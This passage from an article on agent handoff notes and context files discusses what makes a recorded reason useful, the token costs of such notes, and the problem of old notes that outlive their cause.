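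- what would prove the guess wrong;
- the guesses that earlier failures had already ruled out.

By this standard, "as agreed on the call" hardly counts as a reason, because it names an event but gives a later reader nothing to check.

The comments that worked were terse. Chakrabarti's sample begins "r6 | hypothesis", where "r6" means the sixth round. The maintainers could understand it because they all received a prompt that explained the form. They were all models, working mostly on mechanical requirements such as the number of paragraphs. A person who opened the file without that prompt would find no definition of "r6".

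Prohibitions need more caution. If the agent recorded the wrong reason for keeping the 60-second limit, a maintainer may delete a rule that still protects something. Chakrabarti recommends having a person approve deletions and keeping safety-related instructions out of automatic pruning until someone has tested the pruning on them.

### Costs in tokens and upkeep

Clear handoff notes can save a successor agent far more reading than they add. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the notes added less than 3,000 characters to the successor's first prompt. Over the whole task, they reduced the median number of prompt tokens by about 420,000 for Gemma, a million for Qwen and 1.6 million for Devstral. These figures cover only the successor's reading and leave out the tokens used to write the notes.

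Reasons take more tokens relative to what they explain. In Chakrabarti's experiments, comments roughly doubled the tokens a maintainer used in each round. The harness removed the comments before the working agent read the file. When the agent read them too, the files ended up larger and compliance didn't improve. This is a reason to keep the history of a standing instruction where only maintainers will read it. In a progress log, the next agent is also the maintainer, so the reasons need to stay visible to it.

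Old notes are a harder problem, and advice about them conflicts. UT Austin's lecture slides *Repository memory* warn that "a note that outlives its cause misdirects work", while *Agent memory as a file format* recommends saving memories freely because search will never bring up irrelevant ones. The warning is more convincing, since even after the upgrade, a search about large uploads would find the note that the storage client can't join the pieces, because that note is about large uploads.

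People tend to add more to context files than they remove. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues looked at 100 later changes to these files and found that 66 added instructions, while only 19 removed any. A team that adds glossary entries, dates and reasons at the same rate will also need someone to delete them.
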